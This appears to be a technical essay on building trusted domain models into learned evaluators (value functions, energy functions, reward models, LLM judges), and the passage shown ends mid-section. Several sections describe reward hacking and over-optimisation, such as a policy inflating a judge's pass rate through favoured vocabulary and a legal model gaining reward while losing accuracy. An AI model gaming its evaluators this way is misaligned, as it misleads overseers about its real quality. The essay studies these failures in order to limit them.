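# Building trusted domain models into learned evaluators to limit their errors

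## Learned evaluators, their errors, and what it means to fix a part of one

A learned evaluator is a function, fitted to data, that scores a state, plan, design or answer. Another system or procedure then uses the score. For example, a robot chooses movements that lead to higher-scoring states, and a training procedure trains a chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. Because the evaluator is fitted to examples, its scores can be badly wrong where examples are scarce, and a system that searches hard for high scores often ends up there.

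One remedy, which predates deep learning, is to base part of the function on something engineers already trust, such as a law of physics or the rules of a game. They hold this trusted part fixed and fit only the rest to data. Advocates have claimed that an evaluator built this way needs fewer examples and makes smaller errors on inputs far from them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a design can need less data and still fail badly on unfamiliar inputs.

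### Four evaluators

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the return is the total reward that follows. A value function estimates that return. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained one at the company Physical Intelligence for robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot loses a point for every step until it finishes, so the value function predicts minus the number of steps left before success, or a large negative number for an attempt that will fail. When the robot fumbles, the predicted value drops. The policy trains on recorded movements labeled by whether they made enough progress. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, built a newer value model for folding shirts and packing boxes. They conclude from the earlier system that a robot's learning depends strongly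 on the quality of its value function.

Many value functions also use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A dynamics model, by contrast, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It doesn't score anything by itself, but a planner can use it to simulate a sequence of actions and add up the rewards, so together they can evaluate plans.

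Another kind of evaluator, used in chemistry, is a learned energy function. It takes the positions of a set of atoms and returns their energy, and the slope of the energy gives the force on each atom. Chemists fit the function to slow quantum-mechanical calculations, then use it to run simulations several orders of magnitude faster than the original method allows. Atoms spend most of their time in low-energy arrangements, so a lower energy is a better score, and the function overrates a structure when it predicts too low an energy for it.

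A reward model scores the answers of a language model, and its training data are usually human preferences. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns scores into the probability of such a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The formula then puts the chance that a person prefers A at 0.73. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. This value is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a less expected choice changes the scores more. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score.

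The last evaluator, a judge, is a language model that receives a rubric and grades or compares answers. It may need no special training. A developer might ask a judge whether each of a system's written explanations of product defects is sound, then calculate the share that pass.

### Ordinary error, extrapolation error and exploitation

Every evaluator makes some mistakes on inputs like those in its training data. Developers measure this ordinary error by setting some of the data aside and checking the evaluator's scores on it. Most papers report this error, and more data or a better network usually reduces it.

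Extrapolation error is error on inputs unlike the training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) describes how it gets into value functions learned from a fixed batch of past experience. The value function Q(s, a) estimates the return after action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. If the batch has no example of a′ in s′, then Q(s′, a′) is a guess, and the update carries any error in it into Q(s, a), even though the batch does cover a in s.

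The same weakness is easier to see in simulations of atoms. Yuan and Head-Gordon (2025), in *Teachers that teach the irrelevant*, describe "holes" in learned energy functions, where atoms collide or drift apart but the function still assigns them low energy. Training sets leave out these arrangements because real molecules almost never adopt them. In simulations of aspirin, a model trained only on the usual data let bonds break within tens of picoseconds, at a temperature where that is energetically impossible. More training data lowered the test error but did not make the simulations correspondingly more stable. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, have since proved that a model can have tiny average errors in energy and force and still produce a simulated distribution that is almost entirely wrong. This is a worst-case result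 and does not show that any particular model fails this way, but it does show that low average error does not guarantee an accurate simulation.

An optimiser, meaning any process that searches for high scores, exploits an evaluator when it selects inputs that the evaluator scores higher than they deserve. This can happen without intent, because keeping whatever scores best is enough. When the score is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking.

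Sources disagree about how far exploitation of an evaluator is just extrapolation error under optimisation pressure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes reward hacking as a distribution shift, in which optimisation moves the policy into regions that the preference data barely constrain. In its example, a reward model learns to use length as a predictor of preference, and the policy then produces needlessly long answers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, agrees that this happens but argues that it is not the only way exploitation arises. An evaluator can also have a large error close to where the optimiser starts, and a small change in behaviour can then concentrate on that error. Wahi's account seems better, and the difference matters in practice because a remedy that only repairs scores far from the data will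 not correct errors within the data's range.

Wahi also points out that some errors are harmless. If an evaluator scores every answer exactly five points too high, it still ranks them correctly, and no search can exploit the error. The size of an error therefore matters less than whether it favours one candidate over another.

The judge in Wahi's production example wrongly favored certain vocabulary. After a system's revised prompt adopted that vocabulary, the share of the system's rationales that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

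Quality can also fall outright. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that, for a model being trained on legal questions, the training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on separate questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The accuracy check used only 84 questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In a larger comparison on 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training and improved on 4, which leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. Its answers also grew by 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon.

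### How a good average leads to a bad choice

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the third answer, which is rare, has a lot of that feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
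|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This reward ranks A above B, which settles nearly every comparison between ordinary outputs, and its correlation with true quality is about 0.88. A developer who tested it on a random sample would probably be satisfied. But the answer with the highest reward is C, the worst of the three. Gans shows that as optimisation grows stronger, average quality tends to 0.4, compared with 0.743 before any optimisation.

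A simple optimiser draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With four draws, C rarely turns up and the optimiser usually keeps A, so average quality rises to 0.84. With a hundred draws, C turns up about 87% of the time and the optimiser keeps it whenever it does, so average quality falls to 0.47. The fall comes from the extra draws, since the evaluator and its average error on ordinary outputs are the same in both cases.

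*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term over-optimisation for this pattern, in which the score keeps improving while actual quality stalls and then declines. Any claim that an evaluator is safe to optimise must therefore specify how much optimisation it covers. In Gans's example, a trusted part could help only if it affected the score of answer C. A fixed rule that capped the irrelevant feature would remove the problem, whereas one that made the comparison of A with B more precise would improve average accuracy without changing the optimiser's final choice.

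### White, grey and black boxes

Engineers have words for models with and without a fixed part. A white-box model consists of equations derived from theory. A black-box model takes its parameters solely from measurements (Oussar and Dreyfus, 2001, *How to Be a Gray Box*). The standard example is a neural network with no built-in knowledge of its subject. A grey-box model has a part from theory and a part from data. Chemical engineers often call this a "hybrid model", and *Integration of machine learning and first principles models* (Rajulapati, Chinta and colleagues) uses the two terms as equivalents.

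The simplest grey-box evaluator is a sum:

score(x) = trusted part(x) + residual(x)

The residual is the learned correction. For a set of atoms, the trusted part might be a repulsion that increases steeply as two nuclei approach each other, and the residual would be whatever the network must add to match the quantum-mechanical calculations. Training does not change the trusted part, except for a few named parameters in some designs. The earliest hybrids arranged the two parts differently instead of adding them.

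Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a vessel in which cells grow while an operator adds nutrients. They kept the equations from theory and used a neural network to estimate the quantities in them that nobody could measure or easily derive. They reported that the hybrid interpolated and extrapolated much more accurately than a black-box network and needed significantly fewer training examples. They also proposed using it for process optimisation. In that use, the model is an evaluator, because a search for the best feeding schedule ranks candidates by the model's predictions.

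Two years later, Thompson and Kramer (1994) gave the clearest early statement of this division of labour in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*. In their work on penicillin fermentation, a simple process model governed the predictions where training data were missing, a neural network compensated for that model's inaccuracy, and equations for the conservation of mass constrained the result. They too reported better extrapolation and less need for data. Both claims are about prediction, though, and a model can predict well over a range of plausible operating conditions while still rating one schedule far too highly, which an optimiser could then find.

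### Residual learning in robotics

The idea of a fixed part plus a learned correction reached a new audience in 2018, when two groups working at the same time applied it to robots. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-made controller moved the arm towards the gap, and a learned policy added a correction to each command to deal with contact and friction. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-made controller and the combined system each succeeded in all 20 trials. When the blocks were tilted, the combined system succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and the hand-made controller in 2. The correction took under three hours to learn. The learned policy had practised on tilted blocks during training, so the result is not evidence about extrapolation.

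Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, wrote the same scheme as π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s), where π is the existing controller and f_θ is the learned correction. They initialised the network's last layer to zero so that training began with exactly the controller's behaviour. In tests on six simulated tasks, the method improved on the initial controller and needed less data than learning from scratch. In one task, a controller designed for a high-friction block pushed a slippery one off the table, and a million simulator steps of residual training corrected the error.

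These papers are the usual reference for residual learning, and both groups added the correction to an action rather than to a score. Silver and colleagues trained the correction against a critic, which is a learned estimate of Q and had no trusted part. They noticed that a perfect controller with a poor critic can get worse, because training moves the policy towards whatever the critic rates highly. To guard against this, they used a "burn-in" period that trained the critic alone until its loss fell below a threshold. This deals with ordinary error but gives no assurance about actions that the robot has not yet tried. Later work has mostly kept the same arrangement. *Res-HIL* (2026), in which human interventions supply the corrections where a robot fails, still keeps the base policy fixed and learns what to add to its actions.

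Fixing part of an evaluator may reduce extrapolation error and exploitation, or it may only reduce the amount of data needed. A fixed term for the repulsion between nuclei could help with extrapolation because it keeps rising where there are no training examples, so a simulation should not find a low-energy collision there. But the learned residual added to this term could cancel it in that region, and an optimiser can still exploit whatever the trusted part leaves out. Good results on familiar inputs cannot show whether fixing part of the evaluator prevents these errors, even if it needed few training examples. That requires tests on inputs far from the training data, and independent checks of candidates that an optimiser has picked for their high scores.

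## How much a trusted part can guarantee

When an evaluator adds a learned residual r to a fixed, trusted part g, two numbers bound how bad its worst choice can be. The first is B, the largest error of g over some set of inputs. The second is b, the size to which the engineer clips r, so that any output above b becomes b and any output below −b becomes −b. The bound holds however wrong the network that produces the residual is.

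### The basic bound

Let v(x) be the true value of candidate x, and let the evaluator be f(x) = g(x) + r(x). At worst the two errors add, so f is always within B + b of v.

Now suppose an optimiser picks c, the candidate with the highest f, when the truly best candidate is a. The loss is v(a) − v(c), which splits into three parts:

v(a) − v(c) = [v(a) − f(a)] + [f(a) − f(c)] + [f(c) − v(c)]

The evaluator can underrate a by at most B + b and overrate c by at most B + b. Since c has the highest score, f(a) − f(c) can't be positive, so the loss is at most 2(B + b). The loss reaches that limit only if the evaluator underrates a and overrates c, because an error common to both cancels out.

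With B = b = 1, the cases compare as follows.

| Evaluator | Largest error | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted part alone | 1 | 2 |
| Trusted part plus clipped residual, anywhere in the set | 2 | 4 |
| The same sum, where data hold its error to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unrestricted learned evaluator | no limit | no limit |

The outcome in the second row can occur. Suppose two designs have true values of 10 and 6.1, and the trusted part scores them 9 and 7.1, which ranks them correctly. If the learned residual then subtracts 1 from the better design and adds 1 to the worse, the totals are 8 and 8.1. The optimiser picks the worse design and loses 3.9 in true value, whereas it would have lost nothing without the residual.

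A residual therefore makes the evaluator more accurate near the data, but its worst case is worse than that of the trusted part alone. Whether the residual is worth adding depends on where the search goes. The limit of 0.2 holds only if every candidate is in the region that the data cover. If the best candidate is inside that region but the search also reaches outside it, the evaluator can underrate the best candidate by 0.1 and overrate a candidate outside the region by 2. The possible loss is then 2.1, already slightly more than for the trusted part alone.

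Choosing b involves a similar trade-off. Setting b above B is pointless, because the true value is never more than B away from g. Lowering b to 0.3 reduces the worst-case loss from 4 to 2.6, but where g is off by 1, the residual can then remove only 0.3 of the error, however much data it is trained on.

All this concerns a single choice. For a policy that chooses greedily at every step, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a limit on the loss in value of 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the value function.

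### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers know a learned evaluator's average error on a test set but rarely its largest error, and the average gives a much weaker guarantee. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. If the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers is ε², their upper bound on the loss contains a term of ε√N, which grows with every extra draw. They also constructed cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

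The square root arises because an answer that turns up once in N draws contributes only 1/N of its squared error to the average. Its own error can therefore be as large as ε√N without pushing the average above ε². With ε = 0.1, the error can reach 1 for an answer that appears once in 100 draws, and 10 for one that appears once in 10,000 (if the reward scale goes that high). By contrast, an evaluator whose error is at most 0.1 on every answer loses at most 0.2 at any N.

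Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems first rose with N and then fell, as predicted. Their remedy changes the selection rule, not the reward model. It limits how strongly selection can favour rare answers, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. A trusted part with a clipped residual instead limits how wrong the score of a rare answer can be.

### The optimiser's curse

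Most errors are smaller than the worst case, but the candidate with the highest score tends to have an unusually favourable error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is unbiased, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85.

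The effect shrinks when one option really is better, though more slowly than first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the average overrating from the original paper's 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At two standard deviations, the average overrating is 0.21, and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

The expected error in the highest score grows with the number of candidates. For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an average distance of 5.015 standard deviations between the highest and lowest. Because the distribution is symmetric, the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean, or about 2.5 standard deviations. The table extends this to other numbers of equally good candidates.

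| Candidates | Average overrating of the winner, error s.d. 1 | Error s.d. 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 |

If a trusted part cuts the standard deviation of the evaluator's errors from 1 to 0.3, the highest-scoring of a million candidates is overrated by less than the highest-scoring of ten was before. This is the best case for a grey-box evaluator, and it assumes that the errors stay normal, independent and equally small however far the search goes.

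An optimiser can overrate its winner without choosing badly. In these examples all the candidates are equally good, so the optimiser loses nothing by its choice. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the inflated estimate and that the decision itself may be sound. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, likewise separates the estimate from the decision and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about. For example, a chatbot picking one of eight drafts needs only the right ranking, but a company deciding whether a new design is worth building needs an accurate estimate of its value.

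Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy moves each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and moves noisier estimates further. In a grey-box evaluator, the trusted part, g, is a natural starting point. Suppose g's errors and the noise in the measured correction are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate then uses half of the measured correction. Even if every candidate's correction is equally noisy, halving them all can change the ranking, because it gives g more weight relative to the data.

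The curse still applies when errors are bounded. If errors are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the winner among 100 equally good candidates is overrated by 1.96 on average, almost the maximum. A strong search is likely to find errors close to B + b, but the overrating cannot exceed that bound, however many candidates the search tries.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether more search keeps helping depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Power laws have heavy tails and the normal distribution has a light one.

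If errors are at most 2, a candidate that scores 10 is truly worth at least 8, and one that scores 100 is worth at least 98. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so they allow no such guarantee. If true values and independent errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a candidate that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. If the error standard deviation is 0.3, it is worth about 3.7 on average. Either way, a higher score still indicates a better candidate.

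A high score may not indicate high true value if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error with a sufficiently heavier tail. It proves that as the required score rises, the average true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to the average for all candidates, because nearly every very high score comes from an enormous error.

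The usual safeguard in training language models, a penalty on KL divergence, does not prevent this. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. A model that gives answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. It can get the same gain from errors above a million in 0.001% of cases, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the errors were standard normal, the 1% shift would produce a divergence of about 5,000. The penalty is therefore effective when errors have light tails, but can fail completely when they have heavy ones.

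Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for heavy tails and found that their scores on text written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. This is mildly reassuring, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, the larger had seven billion parameters, and nobody can search all possible texts for extreme scores.

Even light-tailed errors are not sufficient. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the evaluator is exact except on mediocre candidates, those within one standard deviation of the mean, where its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value, but about one candidate in a thousand is a mediocre one that scores above 6, while only one in a billion has a true value that high. Strong selection therefore returns almost only mediocre candidates. Learned evaluators seem closer to this example than to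 the case of independent errors, because their errors are larger in some regions than in others.

### Later work on tails and selection

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how well a score tracks the goal among the top scorers. When the error follows a heavy enough power law, the correlation within that group can become negative. They suggest that even a score with an overall correlation of 0.99 may be unsafe for selecting a group smaller than the top 14%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. When errors were normally distributed and varied less than the goal, selecting for high scores still improved the goal. In one heavy-tailed example, where large errors tended to accompany low true values, selecting for high scores drove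 the goal to its minimum.

For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough estimate of when the damage starts. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average. If wrong answers' scores are more spread out, they eventually win. The number of draws at which they catch up is about

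n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means for right and wrong answers are 1 apart and their standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7. This sensitivity makes it hard to set a safe number of draws in advance.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) partly answer Kwa and colleagues in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making any particular answer much more likely, and prove that this limits the rise in score for a family of heavy-tailed rewards. They also find that best-of-N raises the score less than KL-penalised training for that family, because the largest of N scores grows only as a power of log N.

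Their experiment gave the rewards artificially heavy tails by raising the scores to powers of up to 10 while preserving their order. Under the KL penalty, the rating from a stronger, separate reward model rose and then collapsed, but it was much more stable under Rényi penalties. Since the order of the answers never changed, best-of-N would have picked the same answers with or without the transformation. The size of extreme scores thus matters for training on the reward in a way that it doesn't for picking the best-scored answer. For picking answers, *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a check that uses only ranks and labelled outcomes to test whether the top-scored candidates are truly good.

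Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but that clipping has a drawback. A trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to pursue a huge profit over a large one. Clipping only the residual avoids much of this problem, since g can still give full credit for the huge profit. Designers can also clip only the residual when they learn a reward from preferences.

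Clipping the residual also changes what the optimiser exploits. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) points out that for bounded scores, the tail depends on how many answers score near the maximum. Strong search has a similar effect on a clipped residual. Once many candidates have a residual of exactly +b, the evaluator ranks them in the same order as the trusted part, g, so further search exploits the errors in g.

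### What the guarantee requires

The engineer must know the error bound B, and testing a sample of inputs cannot establish it. If 300 random inputs show no error above B, we can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 1% of all inputs exceed it. If 1% do, an optimiser that draws 100 candidates at random has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. To justify B, the engineer needs either a theoretical result, such as a proven limit on an approximation's error, or a set of inputs small enough to check in full.

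B must also hold everywhere the optimiser can reach. A formula for the repulsion between nuclei may be accurate at ordinary distances and far off in a collision. Suppose B and b are both 1, but g overrates one reachable candidate by 5. The evaluator can then overrate that candidate by 6 and underrate the best one by 2, for a loss of up to 8. A stronger optimiser reaches more inputs, so a value of B that was adequate for a weaker one may be too small.

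Finally, the clip must apply whenever the evaluator is used. A training penalty on large corrections keeps them small on the training data but doesn't guarantee that they stay small on other inputs. The code that computes the score must therefore apply the limit, either with a hard cut-off or a smooth function such as b·tanh(z/b), where z is the network's raw output. If a developer later adds another learned bonus to the score, the largest value of that bonus must be added to b.

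## Choosing what to fix and where it enters the evaluator

The bound of 2(B + b) applies to a trusted score with a clipped correction on top, but much of what engineers trust doesn't take that form. They may know an equation but not its coefficients, or know only that a score should never fall when some quantity rises. How much of that knowledge remains after training depends on where they build it into the evaluator.

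One workable procedure is to list what is known, note the range of inputs over which each item holds, and pick a structure in which the learned part can't undo the item within that range. The Tamar Bridge, a suspension bridge in south-west England, shows why the range matters. Its stay cables lengthen in proportion to temperature, so a linear function of temperature should roughly describe much of the deck's movement in any weather. Strong southerly winds also seem to lift the deck in proportion to the square of the wind speed, but this rule is irrelevant in light winds or winds along the bridge. Because the two rules hold over different ranges, they call for different structures.

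The formulas below use f for the evaluator and g for the trusted part, as before, and h for a learned function.

### Trusted output plus a residual

f(x) = g(x) + r(x)

Rudolph, Kurz and Rakitsch (2024), in *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns*, tested this sum on a simulated accelerometer. They generated a signal from the Van der Pol equation, which describes an oscillator whose damping depends on its displacement, and added local effects and noise. From a record 50 time units long, they removed the training data between times 5 and 15. The equation alone reproduced the slow swings but missed the local effects. A Gaussian process, a method that predicts from nearby data and falls back to a preset average where there are none, did well except in the gap, where it predicted zero. The sum did well both inside and outside the gap, because the residual shrank to zero in the gap and left only the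 equation.

A real project may do worse. Rudolph and colleagues generated their data from the same equation they then fixed, so g was right about everything except the local effects. Their Gaussian process also had a preset average of zero, whereas a neural network trained on the same residual has no such default and could output anything in the gap. An unrestricted residual can therefore override g entirely, but clipping it limits the change to b.

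### Trusted output as an input to a network

f(x) = h(x, g(x))

A network that scores building designs might receive a standard stress calculation alongside the raw dimensions. This is convenient because the calculation doesn't need to be in the same units as the score. But the network still produces the final score, and it can rescale the calculation, use it only sometimes or ignore it.

Withholding the raw inputs and using h(g(x)) guarantees that two designs with the same stress get the same score. But if the calculation leaves out something important, no amount of training can recover it.

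In *From Grey-Box to Green-Box*, Bradley, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of substitution for predicting strain on an aircraft wing. They replaced seven sensor channels with five physical quantities, such as forces calculated from mass and acceleration. With neural networks, the raw channels gave slightly lower errors at every training set size. With Gaussian processes, the raw channels did better below 500 training points but then got worse, probably through overfitting. The physical inputs kept the squared error steady at about 5% of the variance. Some raw channels were already almost linearly related to strain, so the formulas had little left to simplify.

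### A learned part that feeds a trusted part

f(x) = g(x, h(x))

As in Psichogios and Ungar's bioreactor model, the network supplies an unmeasured quantity and a fixed equation calculates the output from it. A recent weather model, which Singh, Lavda and Kalousis (2026) describe in *Climate Physics Dynamic Matching*, has a network estimate a velocity field v from the state of the atmosphere. The model then calculates how each weather variable u changes:

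∂u/∂t = −v·∇u − u(∇·v) + s

The two terms containing v add up to −∇·(uv), which only moves u from place to place. In the exact equation, even a very inaccurate estimate of the velocity can't change the global total of u. But the designers added another network for processes such as heating, and its output, s, can create or destroy any amount of u. The total is therefore guaranteed to stay constant only if someone also restricts s. The model had lower errors on weather from 2017 and 2018 than two earlier grey-box models, but all three contain similar physics, so the comparison can't measure how much the physics helped.

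The order of the network and the physics model decides whether training can make the physics irrelevant. Singh, Falkiewicz and Kalousis (2025), in *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics*, point out that a network applied to a physics model's output can override it, but a physics model applied to a network's output cannot be ignored. For example, if a network estimates the speed v and the kinetic energy formula, ½mv², then calculates the energy, the answer is never negative. If the formula comes first and a network adjusts its answer, the energy can be negative. Takeishi and Kalousis (2022), in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*, proved that when the network comes last and is flexible enough, it can fit the training data about equally well whatever parameters the trusted equation has, which makes the division between the two parts ambiguous.

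Computing the final output with a trusted formula may still guarantee very little. If a network supplies v, ½mv² can equal any non-negative number, so the formula fixes only the sign. The engineer should check which outputs g can produce for a given x across all allowed values of the learned quantity. If a pendulum's weight has a mass of 2 kg and the code limits the learned speed to 3 metres per second, the kinetic energy can't exceed 9 joules. Without the speed limit, there is no maximum. Hydrologists have a similar concern about hybrid river models, and Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, propose using entropy to diagnose whether such a model effectively bypasses its constraints.

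Conversely, a network applied after the physics doesn't always override it. The order of composition determines what training can override, but the training method affects how much it does override. In the 2025 experiments, the trusted part was the equation for a frictionless pendulum, and the data came from a damped one. The training method, optimal transport, favours the smallest change that turns simulated motions into realistic ones. The grey-box model had a normalised error of 0.0096, compared with 0.0887 for a black-box model trained in the same way. The gap was smaller for heat moving along a line (0.0217 against 0.0528). However, the test cases came from the same ranges as the training data, so these results provide little evidence about extrapolation.

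Reward model gates, which use a trusted check to limit the possible scores, also rely on giving that check final authority over the score.

### A trusted part that takes over in a stated region

f(x) = w(x)g(x) + (1 − w(x))h(x)

The weight w is 1 inside the region where the engineer trusts g and 0 well outside it, usually with a smooth transition between. The learned part has no effect on the score where w is 1 and determines it entirely where w is 0. One use is a repulsion term that takes over when two atoms come very close.

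The lift rule for the Tamar Bridge is another. Bradley and colleagues built it into the kernel of a Gaussian process, which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. Their kernel assumes that deck acceleration grows quadratically with wind speed in strong winds from the north or south, and assumes only a smooth function in other conditions. They trained this model and a standard Gaussian process on 100 to 1,000 readings, all in winds below 30 miles per hour. The model with the lift rule had lower errors at every training set size, and more data didn't close the gap, because none of it came from stronger winds. This is good evidence that the right rule can reduce extrapolation error, although the trusted part was only a shape, and the data still determined the size of the effect. The model was also harder to fit, with eleven parameters instead of three.

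Setting w before training is safest, because if training can move the boundary, it can shrink the region until the trusted part no longer matters. The scores on either side of the boundary also need checking. Suppose g correctly gives candidates just inside the boundary a score of 5, but h gives similar candidates just outside it a score of 8. An optimiser will then choose the candidates outside, however accurate g is inside the region.

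### Known equations with fitted parameters

f(x) = g(x; θ)

In this structure the form of the equation is fixed, and the data determine only θ, a short list of named numbers. For the bridge, the equation might be deflection = θ₁ + θ₂ × temperature. Training can change the intercept and slope but can't make the line curve. The evaluator therefore extrapolates as well as the equation does, and if the equation has the wrong form, no amount of data will correct it.

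Bradley and Cross (2026), in *Green Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models for Structural Health Monitoring*, measured how knowing a parameter affects the amount of training data a model needs. They fitted Gaussian processes to a wavy surface and found how much of its length each one had to train on before the squared error stayed below 10% of the variance.

| What the model was given | Coverage needed, artificial surface | Coverage needed, vibrating wing |
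|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the waves | 80% | 70% |
| That they repeat, with the period known to within 10% | 60% | 60% |
| That they repeat, with the exact period | 20% | 30% |

The wing was part of a laboratory model of an aircraft. The kernel also let the shape of the wave drift gradually, so the models of the surface were not pure equations. Even so, knowing the exact period reduced the data needed more than knowing only that the surface was periodic and roughly what its period was.

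Fixing a parameter at the wrong value can do just as much harm. If the period is 1% too long, the prediction is off by half a cycle after fifty cycles, with peaks where there should be troughs. An engineer should fix a parameter only if its value is known precisely enough for the most distant input the optimiser can reach, and otherwise fit it within bounds.

### Constraints on shape

Sometimes the engineer can't write down any part of the score but knows a property it must have. If the score must never fall as a quantity a rises, the designer can use

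f(a, x) = h₁(x) + ∫₀ᵃ exp(h₂(t, x)) dt

The exponential is always positive, so increasing a can only increase f, whatever the networks h₁ and h₂ have learned. For symmetry, f(x) = ½[h(x) + h(−x)] gives mirror images the same score. For conservation, the designer can make each store pass on exactly what it loses. The learned part can still override anything the property leaves open, so an evaluator that satisfies the monotonicity rule could rate every design a thousand times too high.

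Measured data can also violate a constraint that holds in the real world. Water is conserved in a river basin, but *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* reports that forcing rainfall–runoff models to conserve it seems to reduce their accuracy. The proposed reason is errors in the rainfall and streamflow measurements. If a gauge misses a tenth of the rain, a model forced to conserve water can't add the missing rain back to predict the river's true flow.

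Even where conservation holds, it may contribute only a small part of a model's accuracy. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark for conservation of mass, energy and momentum, notes that a model can pass every test and still be inaccurate on a real basin. In *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026), a simple unit that conserved mass did not adequately represent the main behaviour of rivers. The largest gains came from adding the first few processes by which a basin stores and releases water, and further complexity usually helped less. No single set of processes is best. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) compared two families of models built from the same mass-conserving units, and the selected architecture was the same for both families in only 173 of 513 catchments.

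### Finding out which knowledge helps

A well-known physical network shows how easily people can credit the wrong assumption. A Hamiltonian neural network learns one function H(q, p), the energy of a system with positions q and momenta p, and calculates the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Motion that follows these equations keeps H constant. Hamiltonian neural networks had predicted pendulums and similar systems better than neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly. The usual explanation was that the Hamiltonian networks conserved energy. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by separating the assumptions built into these networks.

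They first tested energy conservation on simulated pendulums and springs, using predictions 20 times longer than the training sequences. Both kinds of network violated conservation roughly in proportion to their prediction error, and the Hamiltonian network conserved energy no better than the other at the same prediction error. The Hamiltonian network keeps its learned energy, H, constant, but H can differ from the true energy. Training matches only the slopes of H, and small errors in slope accumulate. An error of 0.01 in the slope, over a path of length 100, can change the energy by 1.

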